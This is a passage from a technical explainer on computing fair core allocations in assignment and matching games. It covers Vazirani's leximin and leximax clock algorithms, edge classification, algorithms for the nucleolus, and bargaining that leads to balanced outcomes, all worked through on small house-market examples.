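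In the four-player market, the components are the two trading pairs. Starting from the sellers' corner, (70, 60, 0, 40), the clock begins at 0, which is v1's payoff. The first pair becomes active and shifts towards v1, so u1 starts to lose. The edge u1–v2 is already tight, at 70 + 40 = 110. The second pair therefore joins immediately, and v2 gains while u2 loses:

| Clock | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | What happens |
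|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 40 | the first pair becomes active and the second joins it |
| 15 | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 | nothing |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | u2 falls to the level of the clock, and both pairs stop |

Starting from (70, 0, 0, 100) leads to the same allocation. Both u2 and v1 have nothing, so both pairs become active at once. The first pair shifts payoff towards its buyer and the second towards its seller. Players u1 and v2 both lose, so their combined payoff falls from 170 at twice the speed of the clock and reaches 110, the weight of their edge, when the clock is at 30. The two pairs then collide and stop at (40, 30, 30, 70).

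### Two mistakes the algorithm has to avoid

Merging two components as soon as any edge between them is tight can give wrong answers. Vazirani shows why with a market of two sellers and three buyers, where u1 can make 100 with v1, 100 with v2 and 60 with v3, while u2 can make 60 with v2. The best matching pairs u1 with v1 and u2 with v2, so v3 gets nothing. Suppose the starting payoffs are 60 for u1, 10 for u2, 40 for v1, 50 for v2 and 0 for v3.

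The clock starts at 10, and the second pair shifts payoff from v2 to u2. At 20, v2 has fallen to 40 and the edge u1–v2 is tight, so the first pair has to join the shift. The edge u1–v3 is also tight, because u1 has 60 and v3 has 0, and v3 belongs to a stopped component. If that edge counted as a link, everything would stop with the four players who have nonzero payoffs at (60, 20, 40, 40). But u1 is about to gain, so the payoffs of u1 and v3 will still cover the edge's weight. The correct algorithm therefore ignores this edge and continues until the clock reaches 30, where the payoffs are (70, 30, 30, 30) and the lowest of the four is 30 instead of 20. A tight edge should merge two components only when the next shift would take the sum of its endpoints' payoffs below its weight.

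The second mistake is to stop too much. Vazirani's example for this has four matched pairs, but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose that u1–v1 can make 60, u2–v2 can make 70 and u3–v3 can make 60, and that v1 could also make 90 with u2 or 60 with u3. These are the payoffs at two moments:

| Clock | u1 | v1 | u2 | v2 | u3 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
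| 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When the clock reaches 10, the first pair starts shifting profit from v1 to u1. Both of v1's other edges are tight, so the second and third pairs join the first pair's component. When the clock reaches 20, buyer v2's profit has fallen to the clock's value, and the merged component has to stop.

The obstacle involves only the first two pairs. Seller u1 can gain only if v1 loses, which would require u2 to gain and hence v2 to lose. The third pair joined because of v1, but u3 can gain more than v1 loses. If all three pairs stopped here, u3 would have only 20. The algorithm instead releases the third pair, which immediately becomes active again and continues until each of its players has 30. In the four-pair version, releasing the right pairs also raises their lowest payoff from 20 to 30.

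The algorithm records which component caused each merger to determine what to release. The merged components form a tree, whose root is the component that became active first. When a losing player in the tree reaches the clock, the route from the root to that player's component stops. If several such players reach the clock together, all of their routes stop. In a collision, the route from the root to the edge where the collision happens stops, and so does the corresponding route in the other component's tree if that component was active.

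### Why the answer is right

Vazirani proves that whenever the clock is about to move, the stopped players have the payoffs they would get in the leximin allocation of a market made up only of them. A slightly different, shorter argument uses the leximin core allocation of the whole market, L. The components that cannot move have the same payoffs in every core allocation, including L. Suppose that all the components stopped so far also agree with L, and consider the next stop, when the clock is at t.

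1. Every essential player who has not stopped has at least t. In L, these players must also get at least t, because otherwise the current allocation would beat L.
2. Suppose that the poorest player in the root component is a buyer, who has exactly t. (If it is a seller, swap the two sides throughout.) This buyer gets at least t in L, so moving from the current allocation to L shifts the root component towards the buyers by some amount, possibly zero.
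3. Each merger came from a tight edge between a seller in one component and a buyer in the next. If the seller gets less in L, the buyer must get at least that much more. The shifts towards the buyers therefore cannot become smaller along the route.
4. The route ends at an obstacle. If the obstacle is a seller who has exactly t, that seller cannot get less in L. If it is an edge to a stopped player, that player's payoff is the same in L, so the seller at the near end cannot give anything up. If it is another active component, the same reasoning shows that moving to L shifts it towards the sellers or leaves it alone, and the tight edge between the two losing players rules out any shift at all.

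The shift at the end of the route is zero, and the earlier shifts are no larger, so they are zero too. The newly stopped players therefore have the same payoffs as in L, and the argument repeats until everyone has stopped.

The route also shows a player why they receive their payoff. In the four-player market, it runs from v1 through u1 and v2 to u2. If v1 got more than 30, u1 would get less than 40. Then v2 would need more than 70 for u1 and v2 to reach 110 together, and u2 would get less than 30. The same explanation is contained in a linear-programming solver's multipliers, but someone has to extract it from them.

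The routes also explain why payoffs can be halves when the edge weights are whole numbers. Along tight edges, each payoff is an edge weight minus the payoff before it. If a route runs from a buyer with payoff t to a seller with payoff t, then 2t is a sum of edge weights, some added and some subtracted. If the route ends at a stopped player, t differs from that player's payoff, or from its negative, by a whole number. Every payoff is therefore a multiple of one half.

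Vazirani leaves open where exactly in the core the leximin and leximax allocations lie. Even for finding the players with the lowest leximin payoff, he knows of no simpler combinatorial method than running his algorithm until its first stop. He doubts that there is a simpler method for computing the full allocation.

### Lowering the clock for leximax

The leximax algorithm runs the clock downward from the highest payoff. A component becomes active when the clock reaches its highest payoff, and then shifts payoff away from its richest player. The component stops shifting when each side has a player with the component's highest payoff. The rules for mergers, collisions and releases are otherwise the same.

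The algorithm starts at (70, 60, 0, 40), with the clock at 70, u1's payoff. As u1 loses, the tight edge u1–v2 forces the second pair to shift immediately, as before. After a shift of 15, u1 and v2 both have 55, so the algorithm stops at (55, 45, 15, 55). This matches the middle row of the earlier table because both algorithms happen to move along the same side of the triangle here.

The leximax algorithm must also handle the event that a losing player's payoff reaches zero, which is missing from the steps Vazirani published in 2024. This event cannot cause trouble in the leximin algorithm, because a losing player's payoff reaches the clock first. In leximax the clock falls from above, so a poor player's payoff on the losing side can reach zero long before the component has a richest player on both sides.

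For example, suppose that u1–v1 can make 100, u2–v2 can make 10 and u1–v2 can make 90, and that the payoffs (u1, u2, v1, v2) start at (90, 10, 10, 0). As u1's payoff falls, v2's has to rise and u2's has to fall. After a shift of 10, the payoffs are (80, 0, 20, 10). This is the leximax allocation, because v2 can never get more than 10 and so u1 can never get less than 80. Without a rule for zero payoffs, the algorithm would continue to (50, −30, 50, 40), where u2 pays 30 to sell his house. Treating a losing player with a payoff of zero as an obstacle prevents this.

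### How long the algorithm takes

Vazirani divides a run into *epochs*. Each epoch ends when at least one component stops permanently, so there are at most n epochs. A Fibonacci heap stores the time of the next event for each edge and component. Each epoch needs O(m) heap operations, and each operation takes O(log n) steps, so the epochs take O(mn log n) steps in total.

Most of the running time in his version goes to preparation. To divide the players into components, the algorithm must know which edges are in some best matching, so he tests each edge separately. If removing the edge lowers the worth of the market, the edge is in every best matching. Otherwise he removes its two endpoints, and if the worth falls by exactly the weight of the edge, the edge is in some best matchings but not others. This takes O(m) matching computations. With the almost-linear algorithm of Chen and colleagues,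 each takes m^(1+o(1)) steps, for a total of O(m^(2+o(1))).

This bound relies on the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, which works only for integer weights no larger than a power of n, although Vazirani describes the bound as strongly polynomial. The classification can still be done in strongly polynomial time with a slower matching algorithm. Ramshaw and Tarjan (2012) identified the Hungarian method with Fibonacci heaps as the fastest strongly polynomial matching algorithm at the time. Running it m times takes O(m²n + mn² log n) steps, while m runs of the ordinary Hungarian method take O(mn³).

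### Classifying every edge after one matching

Vazirani asks as an open problem whether the classification can be faster. It can, because every edge can be classified from one maximum-weight matching and one core allocation, which the algorithm needs anyway. This derivation is not in his paper, but it uses a familiar idea from unweighted matching.

1. Draw an arrow along each tight edge. If the two players are matched to each other, it points from the buyer to the seller. Otherwise it points from the seller to the buyer.
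2. Add an extra point z. Draw arrows from z to every unmatched seller and to every matched buyer whose payoff is zero. Draw arrows to z from every unmatched buyer and from every matched seller whose payoff is zero.
3. Divide the points into *strongly connected components*, which are the largest groups where the arrows lead from any point to any other. Standard search methods do this in O(n + m) steps.

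The groups classify the edges as follows:

| Edge | Ends in the same group | Ends in different groups |
|---|---|---|
| in the matching | viable | essential |
| tight but not in the matching | viable | subpar |
| not tight | subpar | subpar |

A matched player is essential unless their payoff is zero and they are in z's group. An unmatched player is viable if they are in z's group, and subpar otherwise.

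On a closed route that avoids z, the edges are alternately in the matching and outside it, so swapping them gives another matching that includes the same players. All its edges are tight, so its weight is the sum of those players' payoffs, and it is also a best matching. On a route through z, the swap may change who is left out, but the arrows at z allow only players with a payoff of zero to be left out, so the weight stays the same. Conversely, the edges on which two best matchings differ form alternating cycles and paths, and each of these corresponds to a closed route of one of the two kinds. An edge can therefore enter or leave the matching exactly when its arrow lies on a closed route, which means that its ends are in the same group.

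In the four-player market at (70, 60, 0, 40), the arrows run from v1 to u1 to v2 to u2, and from z to v1. They form no cycle, so each point is its own group. The two matched edges are essential, u1–v2 is subpar, and all four players are essential. In the shoe market, all the players and z are in a single group, so every edge is viable. The owners of right shoes are viable because they get nothing, and the owners of left shoes are essential.

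This reduces the preparation to one matching computation and a linear-time search. Fredman and Tarjan's algorithm finds the matching in O(mn + n² log n) steps, which is no more than the epochs take if we leave out players with no edges. The whole leximin or leximax computation then takes O(mn log n) steps for any real weights, which is strongly polynomial.

For the earlier two-sided markets of 10,000 players, with 50,000 and 25 million edges, the bounds give these step counts, again without constant factors:

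| How the algorithm classifies edges | Total running time | Weights | Steps, sparse | Steps, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m runs of the Hungarian method | mn³ | any | 50 quadrillion | 25 quintillion |
| m runs of Chen and colleagues' algorithm | m^(2+o(1)) | whole numbers, at most a power of n | 2.5 billion × unknown factor | 625 trillion × unknown factor |
| one matching and one search | mn log n | any | 6.6 billion | 3.3 trillion |

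At a billion steps per second, the last row comes to about 7 seconds for the sparse market and 55 minutes for the dense one. The first row comes to about 19 months for the sparse market and 790 years for the dense one.

### Min-spread from two partial runs

According to the abstract of the November 2025 revision of Vazirani's paper, the min-spread algorithm combines partial runs of the leximin and leximax algorithms, so it also avoids the linear program. Partial runs are enough because the core can restrict the lowest payoff t and the highest payoff h only in limited ways.

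As in the correctness argument, every obstacle to a better t or h is a route of tight edges with two ends. If both ends are poorest players, or one is a poorest player and the other is a player whose payoff cannot move any further, the route puts an upper limit on t. Routes from the richest players put a lower limit on h in the same way. A route from a poorest player to a richest one puts a lower limit on the difference h − t. There are no other restrictions, and in the four-player market they come to

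t ≤ 30, h ≥ 55 and h − t ≥ 40.

Now take any min-spread allocation. If its t is below the limit, raising t and h by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged and breaks none of the three restrictions. Some min-spread allocation therefore has the highest possible lowest payoff. That suggests one way of combining the runs:

1. Run the leximin algorithm until the first component stops. The clock then shows the highest possible lowest payoff.
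2. From the allocation reached, run the leximax algorithm until its first stop, but treat any losing player who has fallen to the payoff found in step 1 as an obstacle.

The second run minimizes the highest payoff while keeping every payoff at or above that floor, so the result has the smallest possible spread.

For the market with the extra pair that makes 20, the computation starts with (70, 60, 0, 40) for the original four, 20 for the new seller and 0 for the new buyer. The leximin clock rises from 0 and stops at 10, when the new seller and buyer have 10 each and the original four have (60, 50, 10, 50). The leximax clock then falls from 60 to 55, when u1 and v2 both have 55 and the original four have (55, 45, 15, 55). The spread is 55 − 10 = 45, the smallest possible. Without the extra pair, the leximin run continues to (40, 30, 30, 70), and the leximax run cannot start because lowering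 v2's payoff would push v1's below 30.

Each run lasts only one epoch, so the two runs together take O(m log n) steps once the edges are classified. In the dense market with 10,000 players, that is about 330 million steps, or a third of a second at a billion steps per second. Almost all the time for the min-spread rule therefore goes into finding the best matching, whereas leximin and leximax may need thousands of further epochs.

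## How is the nucleolus computed?

The leximin rule compares one payoff per player, while the nucleolus compares one excess per coalition. Rounds of linear programs can compute both. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley described the rounds for the nucleolus in 1979:

1. Find the largest ε for which some allocation gives every coalition at least its worth plus ε. The grand coalition doesn't take part, since its excess is always zero. The allocations that achieve this ε form the least core.
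2. Find the coalitions that are now *fixed*, which means that their total payoff is the same in every allocation that achieves the best ε.
3. Keep only those allocations, drop the conditions for the fixed coalitions, and find the largest ε for the remaining coalitions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only one allocation is left.

Every round fixes at least one new coalition, for the same reason that every leximin round finds at least one stuck player. A newly fixed coalition adds an equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so the set of remaining allocations loses at least one dimension. An allocation consists of n payoffs, so there are at most n rounds.

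Step 2 must include coalitions whose excess is larger than ε if their payoff can no longer change. An older scheme by Kopelowitz (1967) fixes only the coalitions whose excess is exactly ε. Könemann, Toth and Zhou (2022) note in *On the Complexity of Nucleolus Computation for Bipartite b-Matching Games* that the best general bound on this older scheme's number of rounds is exponential in n.

Suppose, for example, that a separate seller and buyer who can make 200 together join the four-player market. In Maschler's scheme, ε is 0, then 20, then 100. The second round gives the original four their final payoffs of (50, 20, 20, 80), and the third divides the 200 evenly. In Kopelowitz's scheme, ε is 0, 20, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 100 in successive rounds. After the second round, u2 and v1 together have a fixed excess of 40, but their condition stays in the program and limits the next ε to 40. The other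 extra rounds have similar causes.

The difficulty comes from the size of each program, not the number of rounds. As written, each program has a condition for nearly every one of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

### When single players and pairs are enough

If the core is non-empty, almost all of these conditions are unnecessary. A coalition's best matching divides it into matched pairs and single players, and the coalition's worth is the total weight of the pairs. In any core allocation, its excess is therefore the sum of the excesses of these parts. At (50, 20, 20, 80), for instance, the coalition of u1, u2 and v2 has an excess of 40, of which 20 comes from the pair u1–v2 and 20 from u2.

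In the core, no part of a coalition has a negative excess, so the coalition's excess is at least as large as that of any of its parts. If the coalition's payoff can still change, so can the payoff of at least one part. The smallest excess among coalitions that are not yet fixed is therefore always that of a single player or the two ends of an edge, so the program needs only n + m conditions.

The four-player market then takes two short rounds. In the first, ε is 0, because each trading pair gets exactly its worth in every core allocation. This fixes the two trading pairs. If u1 gets a and u2 gets b, these are the conditions left for the second round:

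| Coalition | Excess | Excess at (50, 20, 20, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | a | 50 |
| u2 | b | 20 |
| v1 | 70 − a | 20 |
| v2 | 100 − b | 80 |
| u1, v2 | a − b − 10 | 20 |

As shown earlier, the excesses of u2, v1 and the pair u1–v2 add up to 60, so the largest possible ε is 20. Only the allocation (50, 20, 20, 80) achieves it, so the scheme ends there.

### Solymosi and Raghavan's algorithm

In 1994 Solymosi and Raghavan replaced the linear programs for assignment games with operations on a graph. Their algorithm starts from a best matching and tracks only the sellers' payoffs, because each buyer gets the rest of what the pair makes. The graph has a point for each seller and one *outside point*, which stands for a payoff of zero.

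The algorithm starts by giving everything to the buyers and then raises the sellers' payoffs in steps. In each step, it looks at the coalitions with the smallest excess among those not yet fixed, and draws an arrow for each one:

- If seller i alone has the smallest excess, the arrow runs from the outside point to i.
- If i and the partner of another seller k have it together, the arrow runs from k to i. The buyer loses whatever k gains, so i has to gain more than k.
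- If the partner of i alone has it, the arrow runs from i to the outside point.

The payoff at the head of each arrow must rise at least one unit faster than the payoff at its tail, while the outside point stays fixed. The slowest speeds that satisfy these conditions are the lengths of the longest paths from the outside point. For example, if the longest path to a seller has two arrows, that seller's payoff rises at speed 2. The payoffs change at these speeds until another excess falls to the level of the smallest one, and the algorithm then draws a new arrow.

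In the four-player market, the run looks like this:

| Smallest excess | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Who has it | Next speeds of u1 and u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 | u1–v2 | 1 and 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 | u1–v2, u2 | 2 and 1 |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 80 | u1–v2, u2, v1 | none |

The first allocation is outside the core, because u1 and v2 together get 10 less than they could make. The second is the buyers' corner. From there, u2's payoff must rise, and u1's twice as fast, until v1's payoff falls to 20. The arrows then form a cycle from the outside point to u2, to u1 and back. Each payoff on the cycle would have to rise faster than the one before it, which is impossible.

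The excesses on a cycle cannot all grow any further, so the differences between the payoffs on the cycle are final. The algorithm merges the cycle's points into one and continues with the smaller graph. It stops when only one point is left, which happens immediately in this example. Raghavan and Sudhölter work through a larger example with three sellers and three buyers, where the first cycle contains only two of the sellers, so another round is needed.

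If the smaller side of the market has s players and the larger side has l, the algorithm takes at most s(s + 3)/2 steps, according to Solymosi, and each step takes O(s × l) operations, for a total of O(n⁴). For 5,000 sellers and 5,000 buyers, this comes to about 12.5 million steps of 25 million operations each, or 3.6 days at a billion operations per second. The bound is the same for sparse and dense markets because the algorithm treats a missing edge as an edge of weight zero and updates the excess of every seller–buyer pair.

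### A faster bound for sparse markets

The three excesses in the example always add up to 60 because they form a cycle. Every excess in the table is the difference between two points' payoffs plus a constant, with the outside point's payoff counted as zero. Around a cycle, each payoff is added once and subtracted once, so only the constants remain in the sum. The smallest excess on a cycle cannot be larger than the cycle's average, and the best ε in each round is the smallest average of any cycle. In the four-player market, the cycle through all three points has an average of 60/3 = 20. The cycle formed by u1 alone and v1 alone has an average of 35, and the one formed by u2 and v2 has an average of 50.

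*A procedure to compute the nucleolus of the assignment game* (Martínez-de-Albéniz, Rafels and Ybern, 2013) uses a closely related description by Llerena and Núñez. For any group of trading pairs, there is a largest equal amount that the sellers can each hand to their own partners before the allocation leaves the core. There is also a largest equal amount that the buyers can each hand to their sellers instead. The nucleolus is the only core allocation where these two amounts are equal for every group. At (50, 20, 20, 80), both amounts are 20 for the first pair, for the second pair and for the two pairs together.

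In terms of the graph, this condition requires that the smallest excess on the arrows leaving any group of points equals the smallest excess on the arrows entering it. Here every single player and every non-trading edge has an arrow, whatever its excess. A missing edge needs no arrow, because two players who can't trade always have at least as large an excess together as either of them has alone. Finding payoffs with this property is the *minimum-balance problem*, which Young, Tarjan and Orlin solved in 1991 in O(mn + n² log n) steps. Martínez-de-Albéniz and colleagues do not make this connection, but it yields a much better bound than O(n⁴). The bound holds for any real weights, and the algorithm never uses a linear-programming solver.

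Up to a constant factor, the time bound for computing the nucleolus of an assignment game is the same as Fredman and Tarjan's bound for finding the best matching, which is the best strongly polynomial bound for that problem. For the markets of 10,000 players, the bound is 1.8 billion steps with 50,000 edges and 250 billion with 25 million edges. The bound for leximin, O(mn log n), is slightly larger, so in these games the nucleolus, which takes coalitions into account, is no harder to compute than a rule that considers only individuals.

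### Equal payments until a second matching ties

The procedure that Martínez-de-Albéniz and colleagues propose is simpler to carry out by hand. It pays everybody the same amount at the same time and reduces the market as the payments are made:

1. Pay every player an amount t. Lower the weight of each edge that is in a best matching by 2t, and the weight of every other edge by t, but never below zero.
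2. Stop when an edge in a best matching reaches zero or when another matching becomes as good as the best one.
3. If an edge in a best matching has reached zero, its two players leave with what they have been paid. Each remaining player receives what they could still make with the departing player on the other side, and the weights fall by the same amounts.
4. Continue with the players who remain.

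The two rates in step 1 make all the excesses that can still grow increase equally. When a single player receives t, their excess grows by t. Two players who don't trade with each other receive 2t together, so t covers part of their edge's weight and the other t adds to their excess. A trading pair's excess stays at zero, so the whole 2t counts towards their edge's weight.

In the four-player market, each player first receives 20. The weights of the two trades fall from 70 and 100 to 30 and 60, and the weight of u1–v2 falls from 110 to 90. Pairing u1 with v2 and u2 with v1 is now worth 90, the same as the original matching. The edge between u2 and v1 is worth zero, so these two players end with 20 each. Seller u1 receives another 30, the remaining weight of the trade with v1, and v2 receives another 60, the remaining weight of the trade with u2. This uses up the remaining 90, and the payoffs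 are again (50, 20, 20, 80).

The paper proves that the procedure ends after finitely many steps but gives no bound on its running time. The formula for the length of a step involves every matching that is not yet optimal, so a program would need a faster way to find when the first of them ties with the best.

### General graphs with a non-empty core

The reduction to single players and pairs only requires that no excess be negative, so it also works when the graph doesn't have two sides. Aziz and Csáji credit Biró, Kern and Paulusma with a 2012 algorithm that takes O(n⁴) time to compute the nucleolus of any matching game with a non-empty core.

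The doubled graph from the emptiness test gives a faster algorithm. If each player's payoff is split equally between the player's two copies, every excess of a single player or an edge appears twice in the doubled graph, at half its size, so allocations rank the same in both games. The nucleolus of the doubled graph gives a player's two copies equal payoffs, because it is unique and swapping all the seller copies with the buyer copies leaves the graph unchanged. We can therefore find the original nucleolus by computing the nucleolus of the doubled graph, which is two-sided, and adding each player's two payoffs. With the minimum-balance algorithm, this takes O(mn + n² log n) steps.

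Consider the four-player market where the two sellers could also make 100 together. The core is non-empty, but the new edge adds a condition with an excess of a + b − 100. Now

2(70 − a) + (a − b − 10) + (a + b − 100) = 30,

so the smallest of these excesses is at most 30/4 = 7.5. The nucleolus is (62.5, 45, 7.5, 55). The excess of v1 counts twice because the cycle in the doubled graph goes through both copies of v1. The sellers' extra option costs v1 12.5, even though v1 has no part in it.

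### Twenty years without an answer for empty cores

When the core is empty, a coalition can be worse off than any of its parts, because the shortfalls of separate pairs add up. In the first round, which computes the least core, a matching algorithm can still find the worst-off coalition. Later rounds must find the worst-off coalition among those not yet fixed, but an ordinary matching algorithm may keep returning fixed ones.

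*The Nucleon of Cooperative Games and an Algorithm for Matching Games* (Faigle, Kern and colleagues, 1998) showed how to compute the *nucleon* in polynomial time. The nucleon is the version of the nucleolus that compares coalitions by the fraction of their worth they receive. The paper left open whether the nucleolus itself can be computed in polynomial time.

Kern and Paulusma found a polynomial algorithm in 2003 for games where all edges have the same weight. They used the Edmonds–Gallai theorem, which describes the structure of the largest matchings in a graph without weights. Paulusma extended the method to graphs where each player has a number and an edge's weight is the sum of the numbers at its ends, but nobody knew how to extend it to arbitrary weights. In 2008 Deng and Fang conjectured that the general problem is *NP-hard*, meaning it has no polynomial algorithm unless a very large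 class of apparently difficult problems has one too. Biró, Kern and colleagues still described the problem as open in 2017.

In 2018, Könemann and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for all matching games, which disproves the conjecture if P ≠ NP. Their proof uses the structure of the least core to replace the exponentially many conditions in each round with a short list.

### The proof for empty cores

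Two separate triangles illustrate the proof. As before, each pair in the first triangle can make 1 and each pair in the second can make 100, so the total is 101. In every least-core allocation, the three players in the first triangle each get the same amount p, between 0 and 1/2, and each player in the second gets 101/3 − p. The smallest excess is −101/3, or about −33.67.

The first step is to find an allocation in the *relative interior* of the least core, meaning away from its boundary when the least core is viewed in its own dimension. In the example, the least core is a line segment, so any p strictly between 0 and 1/2 will do. The ends of the segment can have accidental ties. At p = 1/2, for instance, a pair from the second triangle is 33.67 short by itself, but not for smaller p.

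A matching is *universal* if its players, taken as a coalition, have the smallest excess in every least-core allocation. At an allocation in the relative interior of the least core, only universal matchings have the smallest excess, so they are exactly the maximum-weight matchings when each edge's weight is reduced by the total allocated to its two ends. The example has nine universal matchings, each consisting of one edge from each triangle.

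**Nested odd sets.** Edmonds's description of matchings characterizes all the maximum-weight matchings. In general, it lists players who are always matched, edges that are never used, and odd-sized sets of players that always contain as many matched pairs as possible. Such a set of 2k + 1 players contains k pairs, with one player left over. Könemann and colleagues choose these sets to be nested, meaning that two sets share players only if one contains the other.

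They then prove by contradiction that no player is in every universal matching. Suppose player i were in all of them. Since the core is empty, some universal matching leaves out a player j with a positive payoff. If j gave i a small amount, no universal matching's excess would fall, but the excess of the matching without j would rise. That matching would then no longer have the smallest excess, but universal matchings have the smallest excess in every least-core allocation.

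The largest odd sets act as blossoms. If we leave out any one player from each, some universal matching covers exactly the other players in these sets. In the example, the largest odd sets are the two triangles, and each of the nine universal matchings leaves out one player from each triangle.

When we move from one least-core allocation to another, all the players in a blossom gain or lose the same amount, so one number describes the change for the whole blossom. Suppose two universal matchings leave out different players, i and j, from the same blossom but otherwise cover the same players. Adding i to the players of the first matching gives the same group as adding j to the players of the second. The total payoff of the players in a universal matching is the same in every least-core allocation, because the matching's excess and weight stay the same. Any change in the group's total must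 therefore equal both the change in i's payoff and the change in j's.

**A short program for every round.** Starting from a universal matching, Könemann and colleagues consider three small changes:

- *Adding a player* who is left out increases the coalition's excess by at most that player's payoff, because the coalition's worth cannot fall.
- *Adding an edge* that doesn't lie inside a blossom increases the excess of the matching by the excess of that edge.
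- *Removing an edge* that the matching uses increases the excess by the amount that the edge's two ends are short.

Let δ be the difference between the best ε in the current round and the best ε in the first. In the current round, each of these three amounts must be at least δ, except where the payoffs involved are already fixed. The hardest part of the proof is showing that these conditions imply the ones for all other coalitions. Including the equations for equal movement, the number of conditions in the program is proportional to n + m.

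In the two-triangle example, two conditions determine the second round. Adding the third player of the first triangle requires p ≥ δ, and removing the pair in the first triangle requires 1 − 2p ≥ δ. The largest δ that satisfies both is 1/3, at p = 1/3. The nucleolus therefore gives 1/3 to each player in the first triangle and 33⅓ to each player in the second, so each triangle gets what it can make. Vazirani objected that the least core can leave the first triangle with nothing, but the second round prevents this here.

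The four-player market where the sellers could make 150 together needs no second round. Its only blossom is the triangle of u1, u2 and v2, and each pair in the triangle is a universal matching. Each pair's combined payoff is therefore the same throughout the least core, and these three sums determine the three players' individual payoffs. The total payoff is also fixed, so v1's payoff is too.

### Polynomial but slow

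The first step is the bottleneck, because finding an allocation in the relative interior requires solving the least-core program, which has exponentially many conditions. Könemann and colleagues use the ellipsoid method for this. The programs in the later rounds are short and their coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1, so Tardos's method can solve them in strongly polynomial time.

This method shrinks an n-dimensional ellipsoid. Each violated condition is guaranteed to reduce the ellipsoid's volume to at most about 1 − 1/(2n) of its previous value. Gaining one binary digit of accuracy means halving the width in every direction, which divides the volume by 2ⁿ and takes about 1.4n² reductions. With 1,000 players, that is 1.4 million reductions, each of which needs a maximum-weight matching to find the violated condition. If a matching takes n³ steps, each additional digit takes 16 days at a billion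 steps per second.

Meinhardt (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus*, adds that rounding errors can make the ellipsoid method fail or converge to a wrong solution, which limits its practical use. As with leximin, an error in one round affects later rounds. Ebert and Ellerbrock (2026), in *Nucleolus Computation by Non-Zero-Constrained Optimization*, construct games where changing the coalitions' worths slightly moves the nucleolus by a much larger amount, and the ratio between the two changes grows exponentially with the number of players. These are not matching games, so the result doesn't show that matching games are equally sensitive.

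Solymosi reports that if a seller in an assignment game overstates the value of his house without changing the best matching, the nucleolus price of the house rises by less than the overstatement. With d houses sold, the price rises by at most d/(d + 1) of the overstatement. In the four-player market, suppose that u2 values his house at $300,000 but reports $303,000. The weight of his trade falls from 100 to 97, and the three excesses that determine the nucleolus now add up to 57, so each is 19. The price rises from $320,000 to $322,000, an increase of two-thirds of the overstatement.

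Ebert and Ellerbrock also found a second polynomial method for games with an empty core, which searches directly for the worst-off coalition that is not yet fixed. They give each player a whole number and, among the coalitions whose numbers don't add up to zero, look for the one with the smallest excess. In the four-player market after the first round, for example, we can give 1 to u1, −1 to v1 and 0 to the others. A coalition's sum is then nonzero exactly when it contains only one of u1 and v1. A second search does the same for u2 and v2, and together the two searches cover every coalition that is not yet fixed.

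For matching games, Ebert and Ellerbrock reduce each search to finding a minimum-weight cycle whose edge labels don't sum to zero. At least one such minimum-weight cycle has at most two edges with nonzero labels, so the algorithm can try every choice of these edges and complete the cycle with a matching computation. Their proof still uses the ellipsoid method to solve the linear programs, but no longer relies on the structure of universal matchings.

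### Is there a combinatorial algorithm?

Könemann and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it would be interesting to find a combinatorial algorithm for all matching games, and Benedek and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2022. Hardwick had already found an O(n⁴) combinatorial algorithm for games whose edges all have the same weight. Aziz and Csáji still described the question as open in October 2026 for games with arbitrary weights and an empty core.

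Aziz and Csáji's combinatorial algorithm for the nucleon shows why shortfalls are harder to handle in money than as percentages. If every pair gets at least 80% of its worth, every coalition does too, by the same argument as for the edge test. The first round for the nucleon therefore needs only conditions for single players and pairs, even when the core is empty. In later rounds, the algorithm accounts for fixed pairs by adding to each condition a correction that a matching algorithm can compute. It then uses shortest paths and network flows to find payoffs that satisfy the conditions and add up to the right total.

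Shortfalls in money add up across pairs, so conditions on separate pairs cannot describe the least core. Könemann and colleagues need the ellipsoid method to find an allocation in the relative interior of the least core, and only then can they reduce the least core to a short list of conditions.

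## Can players reach a fair core allocation by bargaining?

The algorithms described so far require someone to know the weight of every edge. In many markets nobody does, and each pair negotiates its own price. These negotiations can also lead to a core allocation, and in the four-player market they lead to the nucleolus.

### Outside options and balanced outcomes

A player's *outside option* is the most they could get by trading with somebody other than their partner, if they had to pay that person what he or she gets now. For a player i who trades with j, it is the largest value of

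w(i,k) − x(k)

over i's other possible partners k, or zero if none of these values is positive. A matching and an allocation form a *stable outcome* if each pair divides exactly what it makes, unmatched players get nothing, and nobody gets less than their outside option. The allocation is then in the core. In a *balanced outcome*, each pair also splits evenly whatever it makes beyond the two partners' outside options.

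For a single pair with fixed outside options, this even split is Nash's bargaining solution. In a market, each pair's outside options depend on what the other pairs have agreed. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2009) credits the idea of a balanced outcome to Rochford, who defined it for assignment games in 1984, and to Cook and Yamagishi, who proposed it independently in 1992 for the networks sociologists study. In sociologists' experiments, participants usually know only who their possible partners are and what each deal is worth. Balanced outcomes match several of the effects seen on small networks, although there are competing explanations.

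In the four-player market, let u1 get a and u2 get b, so that v1 gets 70 − a and v2 gets 100 − b. Seller u1 could sell to v2 instead, so his outside option is 110 − (100 − b) = 10 + b. Buyer v2 could buy from u1, which gives v2 an outside option of 110 − a. Players v1 and u2 have nobody else to trade with. The two pairs are balanced if

a − (10 + b) = 70 − a, or 2a − b = 80, and

b = (100 − b) − (110 − a), or 2b = a − 10.

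The only solution is a = 50 and b = 20, which gives the allocation (50, 20, 20, 80), where each player gets 20 more than their outside option. At the leximin allocation, (40, 30, 30, 70), u1 gets only his outside option, so he could reasonably ask v1 for a better price.

A balanced allocation can still give one side nothing. Suppose that either of two sellers can make 100 with either of two buyers. In the core, both sellers get the same amount, and every such allocation is balanced. One of them gives each buyer 100 and the sellers nothing. It is balanced because each buyer could also get 100 from the other seller, so neither pair has anything left to split. The nucleolus gives everybody 50.

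### The core and the prekernel

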